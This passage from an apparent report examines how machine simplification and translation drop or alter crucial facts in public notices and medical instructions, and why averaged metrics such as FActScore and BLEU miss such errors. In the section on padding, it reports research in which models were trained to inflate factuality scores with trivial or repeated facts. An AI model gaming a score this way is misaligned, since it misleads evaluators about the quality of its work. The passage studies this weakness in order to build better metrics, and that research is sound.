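Simplified texts are a good place to study omissions, because simplifying almost always involves leaving something out. When Devaraj and colleagues published their study in 2022, researchers had paid little attention to factual errors in simplification. They had annotators grade every sentence separately for insertion, deletion and substitution. A grade of 0 meant no change or a trivial one, 1 meant a real change that kept the main idea, and 2 meant that the main idea was lost. The table gives the percentage of sentences with a grade of 2 on the Newsela articles, for the professional editors and two of the systems:

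| Who simplified the text | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional editors | 11.1 | 42.9 | 0.8 |
| Dress (a 2017 system) | 0.0 | 32.1 | 15.9 |
| T5 | 7.0 | 26.9 | 0.0 |

The editors deleted many facts but rarely altered them. The count of their deletions is probably too high, since some of the "deleted" facts had only moved to another sentence. Devaraj and colleagues suspect that the systems learned from texts like these to delete facts, while substitutions mostly originated with the systems.

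The automatic similarity scores of the time tracked the severity of deletions far better than that of substitutions. For BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, the rank correlation with severity was −0.75 for deletions but only −0.13 for substitutions. A score like this falls when half a sentence disappears, but would barely change if "north" became "south". The small gap in output B is harder to detect than a missing half-sentence, because nothing in the output shows that a fact is missing.

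Sentence-level grades can't show whether readers of a whole passage still learn what they need. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) tested what readers learned, using 112 native English speakers and 180 multiple-choice questions about newspaper articles. Participants read the original paragraphs, a human simplification, or the output of one of nine systems. Each question had one right answer, three wrong ones, and an option to mark it unanswerable from the passage. Participants judged at least 14 percent of the questions unanswerable even with the best supervised system (one trained on pairs of original and simplified texts).

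This sounds worse than it is, because readers of the human-written texts, including the originals, also judged 12 to 14 percent of the questions unanswerable. Some questions required difficult inferences. Of the questions that readers could answer from both human versions, 53 to 92 percent remained answerable, depending on the system. So even the best system seems to have lost the answer to about one question in twelve, though some of that is probably chance, since only one person answered most questions for each version.

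The weakest system, Keep-it-simple, cut texts to about half their original length, and readers of its texts answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly. Agrawal and Carpuat suspect that too much deletion was the main reason readers found questions unanswerable, both for this system and for the others.

Each participant in this experiment also had a question to answer, so they could notice that the answer was missing. A parent who receives output B won't notice the omission if they never think to ask about formula.

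Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested systems that are several generations old. Later work suggests that newer models still lose information, though often in subtler ways, such as the vague wording that Trienes and colleagues found in GPT-4's output. Vendeville and colleagues studied sentences simplified by systems based on large language models, which researchers had entered in a 2024 competition. The most common error was loss of important content, which appeared in 19.6 percent of annotations, and contradictions of the source appeared in 13.5 percent. These rates are rough because the annotators often disagreed about such errors.

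Models also omit facts more often than they contradict them when answering questions. The best model on GAMUT missed 29.2 percent of the checklist items and contradicted 4.1 percent. Most of those omissions are less serious than output B's, because a GAMUT checklist includes a lot of background and the answer does not stand in for an official text.

### Leaving things out on purpose

Not every missing fact is an error. Grice's second maxim of quantity is to give no more information than necessary. He compares this to helping someone fix a car. If the person needs four screws, you should hand over four, "rather than two or six". Too much information can confuse people, or mislead them because they may assume that every detail is there for a reason.

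Vendeville and colleagues count the loss of a fact as an error only if the fact is important. They call the removal of unimportant facts "summarization". They also allow "clarification", which means adding an important fact that the source lacks, such as the definition of a technical term.

Deciding which facts are important is difficult. In Trienes and colleagues' study, two annotators read each abstract with the same imaginary patient in mind, but they often chose different pieces of lost information to ask about. Even when the researchers counted partly overlapping passages as matches, agreement was only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who tells a system to keep everything important therefore can't expect two graders to agree on whether it did.

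Keeping every word of the source would not solve the problem either, because readers don't always understand the original. Guidroz and colleagues gave 4,563 people difficult texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, either in the original or in a version simplified by their system, which was designed to lose as little information as possible. With the text in front of them, readers of the originals answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly, and readers of the simplified versions 48.2 percent. For biomedical articles the gain was 14.6 percentage points. Each text had only two questions, so the study can't show whether any particular fact survived. It does show that readers can miss a fact that is on the page, so a good simplification may convey more facts than the original.

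Grice's account suggests a way to make omissions in short notices less misleading. A speaker can cancel an implication by making it clear that there is more to say. Ending a text message with "This is a summary" would therefore remove the impression that it is complete, but a busy parent might not look up the rest. "Making infant formula? See the full notice first" is only a few words longer. It leaves out the instruction to use bottled water, but parents would know that there is an instruction to look for.

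## How one error changes a public message

The boil-water notice is 58 words long and gives the affected area only once, so readers of output A have nothing to compare "south" with. A newspaper article about the same burst main might name the area in the headline, in the text and on a map, and careful readers would notice the contradiction if one of those places had "south" instead of "north".

Official notices are also more vulnerable to a single error than other short texts because they ask people to do something, usually soon. If a household drinks the water at 7 p.m., a correction in the next day's noon update comes too late.

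A notice also reaches many people at once. Suppose each of the 10,000 households gets a correct notice but has a 1 percent chance of misreading the area. About 100 will get it wrong, and most of them will have neighbours who got it right. Now suppose every household reads the notice correctly, but the machine that rewrites it has a 1 percent chance of changing the area. The average number of misled households is still 100, but there is a 99 percent chance that nobody is misled and a 1 percent chance that everybody is. If everybody is misled, neighbours who check with each other will only confirm the mistake.

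People who rely on a translation often can't check it either. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US National Weather Service built a system to translate its forecasts and warnings. A disclaimer beside each translation ends, "If there is any doubt, the English text is always the authorized version." This is little help to someone who can't read English or who sees no reason to doubt a fluent translation.

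### Errors in real messages

During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the US National Hurricane Center posted a warning in Spanish on Facebook. It correctly used "marejada ciclónica" for storm surge, a rise in sea level that a storm pushes ashore. People near the coast may have to leave because of it. Facebook's automatic English translation got the term wrong several times, including as "cyclonic dizziness", possibly because the Spanish word for dizziness is "mareo".

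The error changed the hazard, one of the most crucial facts in a hurricane warning. It probably did little harm, because the people who saw it were English speakers who could easily find the same warning in English, and the phrase was so odd that they posted alarmed and joking comments about it. If Facebook had written "high tide" instead, some readers might have stayed at home near the coast, and nobody would have joked about it. Absurd errors are more likely to be reported than plausible ones, so the known cases probably make machine translation look sillier and less dangerous than it is.

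Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues present the incident as a reason to invest in translation systems trained on weather terms. Some of them work for the NWS or for LILT, the company that supplies its system, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The example supports it, but also shows that an agency can't fully control its own message, since another company's software changed the Hurricane Center's correct Spanish.

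A correct translation can also be unclear to some readers. NWS forecasters in Puerto Rico had long used "tronada" for a thunderstorm. When the agency consulted bilingual staff from different backgrounds, it found that Cubans and Mexicans, for instance, did not recognize the word. A Mexican reader of such a warning would learn when and where to expect the hazard but not what it was, although a grader from San Juan would find nothing wrong. The agency now uses "tormenta eléctrica" or simply "tormenta".

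Chatbots have also made mistakes in material that officials wrote from scratch. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic he had made with a chatbot. It showed where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. Bittle reports that the graphic was inaccurate and that a meteorologist in the state raised it with an emergency-management expert at the University of Alabama.

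The official wanted people to focus on the risk to his county, so the graphic may well have exaggerated that risk. Residents who trusted it could have prepared for wind in the wrong place, and those who later learned it was wrong might ignore the next graphic. The error was also hard to find. Anyone who reads both languages can compare a translated warning with the original, but a graphic made on request may have no original, so checking it requires someone who knows the weather.

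Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, according to Bittle, but experts think its use is already widespread. Emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out information they assume the public already has, so some official messages lack a crucial fact even when written without AI.

### Translated hospital instructions

The evidence on how often machines make dangerous errors is better for hospital discharge instructions, which tell patients what to do after they go home. Like public notices, they are short and full of instructions. Professional translators can also check them without time pressure.

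Figures for live warnings are harder to get. LILT's accuracy score for its Spanish system rose to 99 percent on two kinds of hurricane text in 2023, but the score measures how well the system predicts the words a human editor ends up using. LILT doesn't calculate it for unedited translations, which the NWS uses for urgent warnings, so the agency has had to develop its own way of scoring them.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. An emergency physician wrote four sets of instructions, each 65 to 109 words long, for abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. Each tool translated all four into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, producing 36 translations in total. One professional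 medical translator per language graded the translations without knowing which tool had produced each one.

The translators rated how much information came through, how fluent the text was, how well it kept the meaning and how much harm it might do, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate, and the overall differences were not statistically significant. The translators also found five potentially harmful errors, all from Copilot and Google Translate. That count may be slightly off, because the results by language seem to describe six affected translations, two in Albanian and one in Portuguese for each of those tools.

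ChatGPT-4's clean record is encouraging but not strong evidence of safety, because it covers only 12 translations. A tool that made a harmful error in one translation out of ten would still have a 28 percent chance of making no harmful errors in 12.

The translators commented on errors as small as a single word. In the instructions about bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate turned "dates" into the Albanian word for "appointments". Doctors use "dates" for how far along a pregnancy is, which is probably what the physician meant. A patient might instead worry that she had missed an appointment, or wait for one that didn't exist. The Portuguese translator also objected to Google's rendering of "date". The physician could probably have prevented both errors by writing "how many weeks pregnant you are".

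In its Albanian translation, ChatGPT-4 left the word "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate". The patient might think the number was her own heart rate, but the mistake probably wouldn't change what she did next. That may be why the translator noted the error without counting it as harmful.

Another problem was that Google Translate left the abbreviation "PCP", for "primary care physician", in English in both the Albanian and Portuguese translations. A patient who didn't know the abbreviation couldn't follow the instruction to call this doctor. But the translators also complained that the names of medicines had been translated. They wanted these kept in English so that patients could find the medicine at an American pharmacy. A grader therefore can't treat every untranslated word as an omission.

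In a larger comparison, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and Google Translate on discharge instructions for particular patients. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. In Spanish and Chinese, more than 90 percent of the sentences had no error that could affect the patient's understanding or the instructions. In Russian, the figure was about 89 percent for GPT-4 and 80 percent for Google Translate, and up to 6 percent of the instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the lower Russian scores more to complicated sentences in the doctors' English than to the language itself.

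Rates per sentence can make translations look safer than they are, because a patient needs the whole set of instructions to be right. Delfani, Temizöz and colleagues (2024), in *Google Translate Error Analysis for Mental Healthcare Information*, cite a 2019 study in which 2 percent of Google's Spanish sentences and 8 percent of its Chinese ones could have caused significant or life-threatening harm. Suppose a patient goes home with six sentences, and errors fall on them independently. The chance of at least one dangerous sentence is then

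1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11 percent in Spanish, and 1 − 0.92⁶ ≈ 39 percent in Chinese.

Real errors cluster in difficult texts, so fewer patients would receive a dangerous sentence than if errors were independent, but some would receive several.

Delfani and colleagues themselves had Google Translate render 100 sentences about mental health from the website of Britain's National Health Service. Native speakers then looked for several kinds of error, including critical ones that might put a patient's health at risk:

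| Language | Critical errors | Fluency errors |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 9 | 58 |
| Romanian | 7 | 13 |
| Persian | 3 | 12 |
| Spanish | 0 | 38 |
| Turkish | 0 | 12 |

Spanish had nearly three times as many fluency errors as Romanian but no critical ones, so a patient would have been safer with the clumsier Spanish translation. The results also depended on the format. When Google translated a whole leaflet about depression, the Arabic was much better, with only minor pronoun errors, but bullet points caused new errors in Persian, Romanian and Turkish. An agency that tests a tool on single sentences may therefore miss errors that the tool makes in a notice laid out as a list.

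Human translators make dangerous errors too. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, Chen, Acosta and Barry (2016) found that a professional's Spanish translation contained a sentence that could have harmed patients. That translation was not significantly better than Google's, though the professional Chinese translation was much better. Error rates vary so much by tool and language that no single rate can describe machine translation well. All of these rates come from tools available in 2024 or earlier, and current models probably do better.

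### When the alternative is no translation

Many readers can't choose between a machine translation and a professional one. In US homes, almost 69 million people use another language besides or instead of English (Yoksoulian, 2026). Most of them also know English well, but about 26 million people have a limited ability to understand it, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026) reports that between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local authorities sent most of their phone alerts only in English. Those alerts may contain evacuation orders, which the weather service's own alerts do not.

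Hospitals have the same problem. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* that many hospitals have no way to get written instructions translated, so their staff turn to Google Translate.

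Human translators may also become harder to find. Morrison (2026) reports in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* that Canada's federal translation bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who leave. In June, the Government of Canada announced a new AI translation tool for federal public servants in *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

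Whether a translation that may be wrong is worth sending depends on what readers would do without it. Suppose some households north of the river read no English. Without a translation, 60 percent of them learn at once from neighbours that they must boil their water, and the rest drink it unboiled. A household that drinks unboiled water from 6 p.m. until the noon update loses 99 points, as before, and the loss builds up evenly over those 18 hours. If a translation names the wrong area, all of these households believe it and none of them asks a neighbour.

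| What the households receive | Average loss per household |
|---|---|
| No translation | 39.6 |
| A correct human translation, one hour late | 2.2 |
| An immediate machine translation with a 5 percent chance of the wrong area | 5.0 |
| The same machine translation, with any error corrected after an hour | 0.3 |

With these invented numbers, a machine translation is far better than none, and would remain better until its chance of naming the wrong area reached 40 percent. But it is worse than a perfect human translation that takes an hour, unless that chance is below about 2 percent. The best option is to send the machine translation immediately and have a person check it, provided that everyone sees the correction. For a tornado warning, an hour's delay is as bad as no translation, so even a fairly unreliable machine could be worth using.

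The weather service has made human checking faster. Forecasters in San Juan used to take 45 minutes to an hour to translate a public advisory about a tropical storm. With LILT's system, they took 10 to 15 minutes in 2022 and 5 to 7 in 2023. The system reuses sentences a person has already approved, so the forecasters can concentrate on new ones. This works well for hurricane advisories, which repeat many phrases and come out hours or days before landfall. For urgent warnings, the machine can reuse approved sentences and translate the rest without waiting for a person.

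An agency that gives up its old way of translating also risks having nothing to fall back on when the machine translation stops. In April 2025 the NWS stopped its automatic translations because its contract with LILT had lapsed. Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025) reported that the agency expected to restore them by the end of that month. An employee of its parent agency told the news site Grist that people who didn't understand English were "significantly less safe" in the meantime. According to an internal memo that Grist saw, the NWS also stopped Spanish radio translations in its southern region, where 77 million people live, and did not plan to return to its previous method.

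A good translation isn't always enough, either. For the Natural Hazards Center's *La Voz de la Experiencia*, a researcher interviewed 25 Spanish speakers around Tampa Bay a year after Hurricane Milton. Many had felt unprepared for the storm, despite recent efforts to provide more weather information in Spanish. Their past experience and practical circumstances also shaped how they responded to warnings. The table above is therefore too optimistic in counting everyone who receives a correct translation as protected.

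### Fixed templates

Authorities can reduce the risk of errors by having people check machine translations, as US rules already require for some medical texts. Kokorelias and colleagues suggest matching the amount of checking to the type of content. They would accept AI translations of scheduling and general information after basic checks, have a clinician or other staff member verify routine discharge instructions, and require human interpreters for matters such as consent and end-of-life care. This is a practical way to allocate scarce translators, but even a simple message can contain a crucial fact, such as an appointment date that, if wrong, could make a patient miss dialysis.

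Another approach is to translate the message before the emergency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, has approved templates for 18 kinds of phone alert, including tornadoes, fires and boil-water advisories. According to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025), professional translators prepared them in the 13 most common languages after English, and native speakers and community groups could suggest corrections. There are also videos in American Sign Language. A phone will show the alert in its owner's language first and then in English.

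The FCC had already rejected machine translation for these alerts, although it will keep studying the technology. State attorneys general and New York City warned that inaccurate translations could cause confusion and panic. With a template, the public gets wording that experts have had months to check.

A sender can fill in only its name, the location, the time when the emergency should end and a web link. The phone doesn't translate what the sender writes. The FCC concluded that doing so was technically infeasible for now, and that it could cause confusion in languages with a different grammar or direction of writing. The table shows roughly what would happen to the invented city's notice if it used the German boil-water template:

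| Fact in the city's notice | What a German reader would see |
|---|---|
| City Water Department | the same words, in English |
| a burst main | nothing |
| north of the river | the same words, in English |
| from 6 p.m. today | an end time, but no start time |
| boil water before drinking | the same, and also before cooking, brushing teeth or cleaning the home |
| boil for one minute | boil for three minutes |
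| bottled water for infant formula | only ready-to-use formula |
| safe for washing | nothing |
| 555-0100 | nothing, unless the web link leads to it |
| next update at noon tomorrow | nothing |

Almost everyone who followed the German alert would be safe, even though it keeps only three of the ten facts unchanged, two of them in English, while Output A gets nine right. The alert's instructions are stricter than the city's, so the main cost is some wasted gas and the price of ready-made formula. Specific advice for families with infants is part of the template, so no machine can drop it from a particular notice.

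The area is the weak point, because someone who can't read "north of the river" might not know whether the alert applies to them. Many would boil their water to be safe, but others might not. A city could reduce the problem by entering a district name, which is easier to recognize in any language.

Templates can also contain errors, even after professional translation and public comment. One harmless error is in the German avalanche template, which warns that snow can damage "Eigentümer" ("owners"), where the translator presumably meant "Eigentum" ("property"). Another concerns flash floods, for which the FCC approved both a warning and a more serious emergency alert. The Haitian Creole versions call the first situation dangerous and the second very dangerous, but the German versions call both extremely dangerous, so a German reader has to tell them apart by the name of the alert alone. An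 error in a template recurs every time somebody uses the template, but anyone can look for it in advance and ask the FCC to correct it.

Some emergencies don't fit a template. The FCC decided against general templates for "evacuate" and "shelter in place" because people who receive an order without a reason may panic or ignore it. Some of the specific templates do tell people to leave, but they don't always include the distinctions that local officials need. The City of Berkeley objected to the fire template, arguing that an "evacuation warning" in California means people should prepare to leave, while the template tells families to go now. The FCC replied that under California's definition, people with animals and people who need extra time should also leave immediately. That is true, but the template can't limit its instruction to them. Officials can choose not to use it, but then they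 have to write their own alert.

Phone companies have until June 12, 2028, to support the new templates, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026). The weather service already uses templates for its Spanish phone alerts, worded to avoid characters the system can't transmit, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). But none of the FCC's 18 templates covers a failing dam. A city evacuating the streets below one would still need to write its own alert and have a person or a machine translate it within minutes.

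## Why averaged scores hide a single crucial error

A city that may need a translation within minutes of an emergency must choose a tool in advance, and the easiest way is to compare scores. Most scores are averages, so one crucial error barely changes them. They measure the share of facts that are right, or how close a system's translations usually come to a good one.

### Counting the facts in the output

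Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed a score for biographies that language models write. A person or a model first splits the output into facts, which the paper calls "atomic facts". A checker then looks up each fact in a trusted source (Wikipedia, for the biographies) and marks it as supported or not. The score is

FActScore = supported facts in the output / all facts in the output

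A system's overall score is the average over all its outputs, excluding prompts it declined to answer. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent.

Min and colleagues count facts because sentences are too coarse to grade as a whole. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, graders who check such small units also don't need to decide what counts as "partial support".

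For the boil-water notice, the trusted source is the city's own text, and FActScore equals the precision calculated earlier. Output B gets the highest score, 1.0, even though it omits the line about infant formula. Outputs A and C each get 0.9.

FActScore does not measure recall, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a short biography of Mary I of England gets its facts right and explains how she lost her place in the line of succession, but leaves out how she regained it and became queen. They recommend reporting the average number of facts alongside the score. This would help reveal when a system writes very little, but it would not catch output B, which is missing only one fact.

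### Counting the required facts

Nugget recall starts from a list of facts that the output should contain. *The Great Nugget Recall* describes an automated version, in which GPT-4o reads the relevant documents and builds up a list of at most 30 nuggets. It labels each one vital or okay and keeps the top 20. It then reads the answer and marks each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported. The simplest score is

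recall = fully supported nuggets / all nuggets on the list

A partially supported nugget earns nothing. With the notice's ten facts as the list, outputs A, B and C all score 0.9, as before.

Neither score distinguishes output A from output C, because both give every fact equal weight. Min and colleagues list equal weighting among FActScore's assumptions.

### Padding

If every fact counts equally, one wrong fact in an output with *n* facts lowers precision by 1/*n*. Suppose output A also included ten true and harmless facts, such as the department's address and opening hours. Its precision would rise from 0.90 to 0.95. Adding 90 such facts instead would raise it to 0.99. The notice would still name the wrong side of the river, and the error would be harder to spot among the extra facts.

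In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a model can exploit an averaged score. They trained models to write biographies full of trivial facts, or to repeat easy facts in different words. Trivial facts raised one Mistral model's FActScore from 54.0 to 83.0 percent, and repetition raised it to 78.0 percent. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2 percent with trivial facts. In another experiment, they made some of the true facts in ordinary biographies false, then padded the biographies with sentences from these trained models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

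CORE, a proposed remedy, filters the facts before they are checked. It drops repetitions and favours facts that would be hard to guess from the type of text alone. "He is a person" adds nothing to a biography, so it no longer counts. With the filter, the Mistral model's score for trivial biographies fell to 36.2 percent, while its score for normal ones fell only slightly, from 54.0 to 49.6 percent.

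This filter stops padding from hiding errors, but it doesn't make crucial errors count for more. At best, it would return the padded output A to about 0.9. Facts that are hard to guess are also not necessarily important. In a boil-water notice, the phone number is much harder to guess than the instruction to boil water, so such a filter could keep the number and drop the instruction. Jiang and colleagues do let users set their own weights, but then someone has to decide which facts matter.

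### An experiment with the key fact

Wanner and colleagues tested what happens to these scores when only the key fact is wrong or missing. Their dataset, VITALERRORS, has 6,733 queries. Of these, 3,733 are open-ended, such as "Tell me about George Washington", and 3,000 have a single answer, such as the number of planets in the solar system. GPT-4o answered each query with a paragraph, then made two altered copies, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that got it wrong.

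One query asks which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The intact answer begins by identifying him as Apache. The copy with the fact missing lacks that first sentence, and the wrong copy has "Sioux" in place of "Apache". The table gives the average scores in percent:

| Score | Type of query | Intact | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | open-ended | 83.62 | 83.58 | 78.84 |
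| FActScore | single-answer | 82.58 | 82.75 | 76.63 |
| Nugget recall | open-ended | 24.35 | 18.61 | 23.23 |
| Nugget recall | single-answer | 27.71 | 19.13 | 23.49 |

Leaving out the key fact made almost no difference to FActScore, and for single-answer queries the score rose slightly. On average, the deletions removed about nine of an open-ended answer's 29 facts, but the remaining facts were as accurate as before.

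Wrong key facts lowered FActScore by 5 to 6 points, which is close to what simple arithmetic would give. One wrong fact among 29 should lower the score by 3.4 points. The actual drop for open-ended answers was 4.8, probably because changing one word can make more than one fact false. An error in a background detail would have lowered the score by about the same amount.

Wanner and colleagues also calculated the score after each successive fact. For single-answer queries with a wrong key fact, precision was only around 60 percent at the start, where the false answer usually appeared. It then rose as true background facts diluted the error.

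Nugget recall fell when the key fact was missing, as it should. But even the intact answers scored below 28 percent, because the nugget lists came from source documents and contained many facts that a one-paragraph answer didn't need. A grader who sees a recall of 19 percent can't tell whether the answer lacks its key fact or is just short.

### Scoring only the vital facts

Wanner and colleagues' alternative, VITAL, has GPT-4o label the facts by how important they are to the query, whether or not they are true. Two of the scores are ordinary precision and recall for the vital facts alone:

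vital precision = supported vital facts in the output / all vital facts in the output

vital recall = required vital facts that the output contains / all required vital facts

The other two measures are flags for the whole output. The wrong-fact flag is 1 if at least one vital fact in the output is unsupported, and the missing-fact flag is 1 if the output lacks at least one required vital fact. Each flag is otherwise 0.

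Suppose a grader labels five facts in the boil-water notice as vital: the area, the start time, the main instruction, the boiling time and the line about formula.

| Output | Vital precision | Vital recall | Wrong-fact flag | Missing-fact flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong area) | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1 | 1 |
| B (formula line missing) | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0 | 1 |
| C (wrong cause) | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0 | 0 |

Vital recall and the missing-fact flag both separate A and B from C. A grader who rejects every flagged output would reach the same verdicts as the water engineer. But this depends entirely on the labels. If the grader had not thought of infants and labelled the formula line only "okay", output B would have perfect scores and no flags.

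On VITALERRORS, the results were less clear-cut. For the flags, the table gives the percentage of answers flagged, so lower is better:

| Measure | Type of query | Intact | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital precision | open-ended | 82.69 | 82.88 | 75.40 |
| Vital precision | single-answer | 72.81 | 72.22 | 48.73 |
| Vital recall | open-ended | 40.90 | 29.91 | 37.89 |
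| Vital recall | single-answer | 52.44 | 27.45 | 36.70 |
| Wrong-fact flag | open-ended | 52.70 | 45.48 | 73.79 |
| Wrong-fact flag | single-answer | 45.03 | 42.17 | 89.53 |
| Missing-fact flag | open-ended | 87.22 | 91.18 | 88.58 |
| Missing-fact flag | single-answer | 54.30 | 68.10 | 68.47 |

For single-answer queries, a wrong key fact lowered vital precision by 24 points, four times as much as it lowered FActScore. The wrong-fact flag caught 89.5 percent of the answers with that error, but it also marked 45.0 percent of the intact ones.

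Some of the flags on intact answers caught real errors, since "intact" means only that nobody had tampered with the answer, and GPT-4o surely made some mistakes of its own. But because one unsupported fact is enough to raise the flag, it is also raised whenever the checker wrongly judges a fact unsupported or the source doesn't mention a true one. This happens more often when the model labels more facts as vital. Intact single-answer responses had about four vital facts each and open-ended ones about eleven, so it is no surprise that the open-ended ones were flagged more often.

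Omissions were harder to catch. The missing-fact flag marked 68.1 percent of the single-answer responses that lacked their key fact, but also 54.3 percent of the intact ones. It marked nearly every response to open-ended queries, because the lists contained almost ten vital nuggets per query and few one-paragraph answers covered them all. Wanner and colleagues note that it isn't clear which fact in a biography matters most. The most important facts are easier to identify in an official notice, because it is meant to get people to do specific things.

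### How translation scores work

Automatic scores for translations usually don't count facts. BLEU, the oldest one still in wide use, calculates what share of the output's single words also appear in a human reference translation, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, reduces it if the output is shorter than the reference, and multiplies by 100.

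In this English example, the city's notice is the reference, punctuation is ignored, and output C begins "A pump has failed" where the city wrote "A water main has burst". In output A, 57 of the 58 single words match the notice, as do 55 of the 57 two-word runs, 53 of the 56 three-word runs and 51 of the 55 four-word runs, which gives a BLEU score of 95.5.

| Change to the notice | BLEU |
|---|---|
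| "homes" becomes "houses" | 95.5 |
| "north" becomes "south" (output A) | 95.5 |
| the main becomes a pump (output C) | 90.6 |
| the formula line is missing (output B) | 86.4 |

The most dangerous of the three outputs gets the highest score, the same as a notice with a harmless synonym. BLEU is meant for whole test sets, so a score for one short notice is only an illustration. But a test-set score adds up such matches over many sentences, and "south" still lowers it no more than a harmless synonym does.

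A related score, chrF++, also compares runs of letters, which makes it fairer to languages whose words have many endings. But it still doesn't weight words by how much they matter.

Learned metrics are models trained on translations that people have graded, and they predict a grade for a new translation. Some, such as COMET, use the source, the output and a reference, while others, such as COMETKiwi, need only the source and the output. Learned metrics recognize synonyms, so they shouldn't penalize "houses" much, but it is less certain that they will penalize "south".

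### Names and numbers

*Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation* (Alves, Rei and colleagues, 2022) tested whether metrics score a good translation above one with a planted critical error. The translations were between English and Portuguese and from Spanish into English, and the errors were of five kinds: a wrong name, a wrong number, a reversed negation, an insertion and a deletion. BLEU and other word-overlap metrics did worst, scoring the faulty translation higher most of the time. Older learned metrics did better on negations, insertions and deletions, but poorly on names and numbers. Learned metrics introduced in 2022 did much better overall, though numbers were still the weakest category for those that used a reference.

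The test was especially difficult for metrics that use a reference. Alves and colleagues made each faulty translation by changing one detail in the reference itself, so the two were nearly identical, while the good translation came from a machine and had different wording. This is an extreme case, but a real translation with one wrong name can also be closer to the reference than a correct translation that is worded more freely.

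Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, found the same problem in an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar the texts are. Each test compared an original text with a near-copy containing one wrong fact (beryllium instead of magnesium, for example) and with a faithful rewrite. In 99.58 percent of 8,327 cases, the model rated the near-copy as more similar to the original. This may be partly because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. Even after training on this task, the model chose the faithful rewrite only 29 percent of the time.

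Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*. They paired each of 1,850 English sentences with a correct Greek translation and a copy of that translation containing one error. COMETKiwi scored the correct translation higher in 94.49 percent of cases, compared with 89.30 percent for the best embedding model. A household needs dates, times and numbers to know when to start boiling its water and for how long, but COMETKiwi was markedly weaker on dates and times, and it did worse than the embedding models on numbers.

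Choosing between two translations is also easier than what a city has to do. The city has only one translation and no correct version to compare it with, so it would have to know whether that translation's score is suspiciously low.

The newest evidence again suggests that metrics have particular trouble with names. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) left the translations alone and corrupted the references in seven ways, to test whether metrics would wrongly score a translation higher against a corrupted reference than against a clean one. The two best learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, did so in at most 14 percent of cases for six of the seven types, but in 27 and 23 percent of cases, respectively, when the references had swapped names.

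The figure for swapped names was 98 percent for the letter-based score chrF, but this probably reflects more than a weakness on names. The average score rose by 43 points when the names in the reference were wrong. A wrong name should lower the score, because it makes the reference less similar to a correct translation, so the corrupted references may have differed from the clean ones in other ways too. If so, the figures for the learned metrics are also uncertain.

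Metrics are much better at detecting obviously bad text than subtle errors. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), every metric gave a reasonable translation a better score than an unrelated one or a version with its words shuffled, but none was reliable across all the subtler types of error. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, reports that automatic scores generally agree with human judgement but often don't reflect which words in a sentence are important.

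### When is a translation system usable?

In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) used average scores to decide which systems aid workers and governments could rely on. They tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several general language models on 2,100 sentences, most of them about the COVID-19 pandemic, in 36 languages. They called a system usable for a language if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it passed only one of these thresholds.

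Neither threshold came from research on emergencies. The BLEU threshold follows a rule of thumb in Google's documentation, which describes scores from 30 to 40 as "understandable to good translations" and scores above 60 as "quality often better than human". Outputs A, B and C would all score above 60. The chrF++ threshold comes from a project that used it as a minimum when looking for toxic content in translations.

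All nine of the most widely used languages in the test, such as Spanish, Arabic and Swahili, had at least one usable system for translating both to and from English. Among the languages that aid organizations had identified as priorities, many of them African, about half had a usable system for translating into English. Only Khmer and Lingala had one for translating from English, which matters more for a city's notice.

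Bansal and colleagues ran the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning turned off and used small, fast versions of Gemini and Claude, so the best current models might do better. Scores can also change without warning. Google's chrF++ score for translating Somali into English fell by 20 points between 2023 and 2025 and recovered by 2026.
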